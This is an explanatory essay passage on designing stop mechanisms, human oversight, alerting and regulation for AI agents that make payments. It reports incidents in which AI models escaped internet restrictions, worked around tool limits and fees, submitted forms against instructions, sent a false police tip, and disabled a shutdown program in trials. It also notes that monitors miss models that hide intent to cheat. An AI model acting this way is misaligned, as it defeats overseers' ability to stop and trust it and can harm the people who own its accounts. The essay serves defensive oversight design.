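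Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take far longer. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

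That incident involved no payments, but at the example's rate of $10,000 a second, an agent would have sent about $9 million before the alert, another $1.8 million before the review began, and $90 million more before the stop. Cutting the final step from 35 seconds to zero would have saved $350,000 of that. OpenAI announced Control Room about two months after the incident. It addresses the failed stop more directly than the confusion about whether to use the stop.

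Cutting off a model's output may not stop its payments. If a payment agent has written a program to work through a list of 10,000 invoices, the program keeps paying them after the model stops, because it runs without the model. A financial agent therefore needs a second stop at the bank, broker or wallet, which every payment has to pass through.

### A stop that does not need the agent's cooperation

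Many agents will stop when told to, but an owner needs a way to stop the ones that don't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of this behavior as persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it looked for a way around the obstacle instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. A payment agent could easily receive one, such as an instruction to pay an invoice today from an account that has reached its limit.

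Another case in the report is closer to an ordinary mistake. Evaluators told Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. An agent whose owner told it to "prepare the transfer and wait for me" would send the money if it made the same mistake.

In May 2025, Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported that OpenAI's o3 model disabled a shutdown program in 7 of 100 trials, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI has since replaced o3, and the trials did not involve money. Anthropic says that its cases had minimal impact, and it has no figure for how often agents in general behave this way. Even so, a shutdown control that failed as often as it did in Palisade's trials would be too unreliable to be the final safeguard on a company's bank account.

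OpenAI put its stop in the software that runs the models because researchers write the code for each job themselves and change it often. The same reasoning applies to a financial agent, whose instructions, tools and model may change every week, while the bank's authorization system changes slowly and handles every payment. The owner can revoke the agent's credentials there without relying on the agent's code, provided the agent can't issue itself new credentials.

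OpenAI also designed Control Room to "fail closed", which means that if the service breaks down, no job can get any output. That is sensible for research, where losing an afternoon does little harm. For a company that has to pay wages or post collateral by 3 p.m., blocking every payment could do more harm than the agent. Such a company could cut off only the agent when the service fails and give staff a separate way to make payments by hand.

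### Someone with the authority to stop it

OpenAI's reviewer looked at the alert within minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours. At Knight Capital, senior staff watched the positions grow but had no written guidance on when to disconnect the system. In both cases, people saw the problem, but the organization had not decided who should act on it.

A firm can name the person on duty and set the conditions for a stop in advance. For example, that person could be told to stop the agent if it pays more than three new recipients in a minute and they can't explain why within 60 seconds. The firm also has to promise not to punish a reasonable false alarm, because an employee who expects to be blamed for interrupting a profitable strategy will spend the first minutes looking for more evidence.

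Someone has to be on duty whenever the agent can spend. If the agent runs around the clock, that is 168 hours a week, which takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Many small companies can't afford that for an agent that pays invoices. They could let it pay only during office hours, which costs nothing and prevents payments on nights and weekends, when a fault would run longest.

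Someone also has to decide what the agent does when nobody answers an alert. If it keeps running until a person intervenes, a missed alert can be very expensive. If it stops after, say, two minutes without an answer, the firm will sometimes lose a few hours of harmless work. Stopping is usually better for an agent that makes payments that are final.

### How well people supervise fast automation

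Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. Norman Mackworth tested the effect in 1948 with volunteers who watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps. They had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by 10% to 15% within about half an hour.

Oversight is also difficult because people learn to rely on automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers a flight simulation in which a program monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught only about a third of the missed faults when the program's reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when it varied. They also did much better when monitoring the engines was their only job.

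Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) that people working without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to respond to, while people with an aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to point out. Because the aid was usually right, the lack of an alert seemed like evidence that nothing was wrong.

Taking back control also takes time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume driving when asked to do so without an emergency. At $10,000 a second, those delays would amount to $20,000 to $260,000. A driver only has to look up at the road, while someone who supervises a payment agent may have to open several screens to find out what it is doing.

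These were mostly short experiments with volunteers, on systems much simpler than those on a trading desk. Professionals who know they are responsible may do better. But the staff on Citigroup's covering desk had other work to do, and the volunteers in the flight simulation did badly when they also had other work.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster than a person or can weigh more factors, a person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For an agent that sends 20 payments a second, the supervisor can watch the total, the number of new recipients and the share of rejected payments, and leave checks on individual payments to automatic rules.

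### Alerts that people will read

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a day, of which 20 are wrong, and a detector catches 95% of the wrong payments but also flags 1% of the correct ones. It produces about 1,019 alerts a day, of which 19, or one in 54, are real. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 34 hours of work each day.

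In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most volunteers responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Someone who has learned that one alert in 54 is real may therefore investigate very few of them, which helps explain why Citigroup's trader dismissed most of the warnings unread.

The detector could hold all 1,019 payments automatically and interrupt a person only when the held payments total more than a set amount, such as $20,000, or share a new recipient. Staff can review the rest in batches. This delays about 1,000 correct payments a day, which is tolerable for invoices due next week but not for a trading strategy.

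A second AI model can do some of the review. OpenAI has one that reviews everything a frontier model does during reinforcement learning and raises an alert if it finds a problem. Such a monitor can examine every payment without getting tired, but it may share the agent's blind spots if both run on the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that monitors also depend on how much a model reveals, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. A monitor that checks the payment records avoids that weakness.

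### Safe states, records and drills

Somebody has to decide before an emergency what "stopped" means for each agent. The answer depends on what the agent leaves open:

| Agent's job | What the stop should block | What has to keep working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying suppliers | New payments, and pending ones where the bank allows it | Refunds, order cancellations and payments by staff |
| Quoting prices to buy and sell shares | All quotes | Manual trades that reduce the position |
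| Trading a share against a hedge | New pairs of trades | The protective half of an unfinished pair |
| Borrowing against cryptocurrency | New loans | Repayments and extra collateral |

The third row is the hardest to automate because some software has to keep trading after the stop to complete the hedge. A simple program with fixed rules and its own size limit should do this, so that the firm isn't relying on the agent it has just stopped.

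Staff then need to know what is still pending. In the opening example, the 200 pending payments become final at a rate of 20 a second. If the bank handles withdrawals one at a time and each takes a tenth of a second, the owner can withdraw at most 100 of them. A single request covering everything the agent sent after a certain moment would avoid this delay, much as exchanges can cancel all of a firm's orders at once. This requires a record of which agent sent each payment and whether it is pending, withdrawn or final, kept where the agent can't alter it.

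A complete record is of little use unless someone searches it in time to act. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September. A US company that took that long to find a duplicate payment would be well past the five-banking-day deadline for reversing it through the clearing house.

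Drills show whether these controls work together. A useful drill starts without warning, in a test account or with tiny sums, and a colleague times how long staff take to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. If that takes four minutes and payments become final in ten seconds, the firm is relying almost entirely on its spending limit to contain losses. It can then set the limit at a sum it could afford to lose.

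The drills can also keep supervisors attentive. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners regularly have something to find. A firm could similarly insert dummy payments that its bank is set to refuse. OpenAI continuously tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet. A company with a payment agent could have another model try to get past the spending limit, which would test the limit as well as the supervisors.

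### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit requirement for a stop. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, an organization using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

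The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover several of the requirements above, but they generally don't apply to trading or payment agents. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes only two that are specific to finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. An agent that decides whether to lend someone €5,000 would therefore normally be high-risk, but an agent that pays suppliers would not be, even if it sent €5 million to the wrong one.

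The reason for the omission is that the list concentrates on harm to people's health, safety and rights, and financial law already regulates many of the firms involved. RTS 6 requires EU trading firms to have a kill switch, whatever the AI Act requires. But a manufacturer that runs its own payment agent isn't a trading firm, so neither law requires it to have one.

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

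A legal duty to have human oversight also doesn't make the oversight effective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He feared the policies would make flawed systems easier to adopt, with a supervisor there to take the blame. Article 14 is better than many because it mentions overreliance and requires a working stop, but it sets no time limit. A stop that takes five minutes might therefore comply even if payments become final in ten seconds.

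The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, covers a wider range of agents but can't make binding rules. In June it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the draft called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. The draft also warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene.

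The final version followed on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". That was sensible, because a manager can usually assume that a new employee knows a $2 million invoice for office plants must be a mistake, but an agent may not infer that.

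PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that four of the 12 practices cover firm-wide governance and eight cover managing AI risks from a system's first use to its retirement. The report also warns that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions. A firm that tested its stop mechanism in January may therefore need to retest it in March if it has since connected the agent to a second bank.

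*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the US Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, tells banks how to test and monitor the models they use. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable in itself, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

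Suppose a bank's language-model agent proposes a payment, a statistical model scores it for fraud, and a simple program with fixed rules blocks it if it exceeds $10,000. The guidance covers the fraud model but excludes the agent and the fixed-rule program. The bank could therefore follow the guidance fully and have examined only one of the three programs that determine whether the money leaves.

Banks still have to manage the risks of the other two. Under the footnote, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for excluded tools, and regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion the same way and notes that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of agentic AI. Until the agencies issue more specific guidance, each bank has to decide for itself what counts as a sufficient way to stop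 an agent.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | FSB practices | SR 26-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Binding | None | Not enforceable in itself |
| Trading and payment agents | Generally outside | Included, at financial firms | Outside |
| Main demand on oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Risk-based triggers for human approval | For excluded tools, whatever the bank's general governance requires |
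| Date | Due to apply from December 2027 | Final version October 2026 | April 2026 |

### Should a person approve large transfers?

Breeden told central bankers in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". If an agent makes 20 payments a second and each approval takes a minute, 1,200 people would have to approve payments without a break to keep up.

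But she objects to approving everything, and most proposals for approval are much narrower. In many businesses, a few payments account for most of the money. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day worth $3 million in total, and 30 of them, each above $50,000, account for $2 million. One person can review those 30 in an hour, at two minutes each, and cover two-thirds of the value. A limit on the total can protect most of the remaining $1 million.

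The size of a payment is an imperfect guide to its risk. A company can probably recover $60,000 that an agent mistakenly pays to a supplier it has used for ten years, but $8,000 in stablecoins sent to a new address may be gone for good. The threshold should therefore be lower for new recipients and for payments that nobody can reverse.

The best argument against mandatory approval is that approvers make mistakes too. All three approvers of Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment misunderstood the software in the same way, so the second and third approvals added almost nothing. An approval is more useful if the approver has to enter the expected amount and recipient from the original invoice before seeing the agent's version. The software can then compare the two sets of details, and a person who is tired or in a hurry can't approve the payment just by clicking "yes".

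Hard limits on size and price work better than approval for urgent trades, because a two-minute wait to hedge a falling portfolio may cost more than a slightly wrong order. Most large payments to suppliers can wait an hour for approval without harming anyone.

There is a good case for mandatory approval of large, irreversible payments that aren't urgent, but the threshold is harder to write into law. A $10,000 threshold would interrupt a corporate treasury all day, yet it could exceed a household's entire savings. A better rule might require banks and wallet providers to let each owner set a threshold, apply a cautious default if the owner doesn't, and prevent the agent from changing the threshold.

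The bank or wallet would also have to enforce the approval. An owner who only tells an agent to ask before large payments is relying on the kind of instruction that Claude Haiku 4.5 misread when it submitted the forms. If the bank holds the payment until the owner confirms it on a separate device, the money stays in the account even if the agent misunderstands the instruction. If the owner doesn't reply, the request should expire rather than count as approved.
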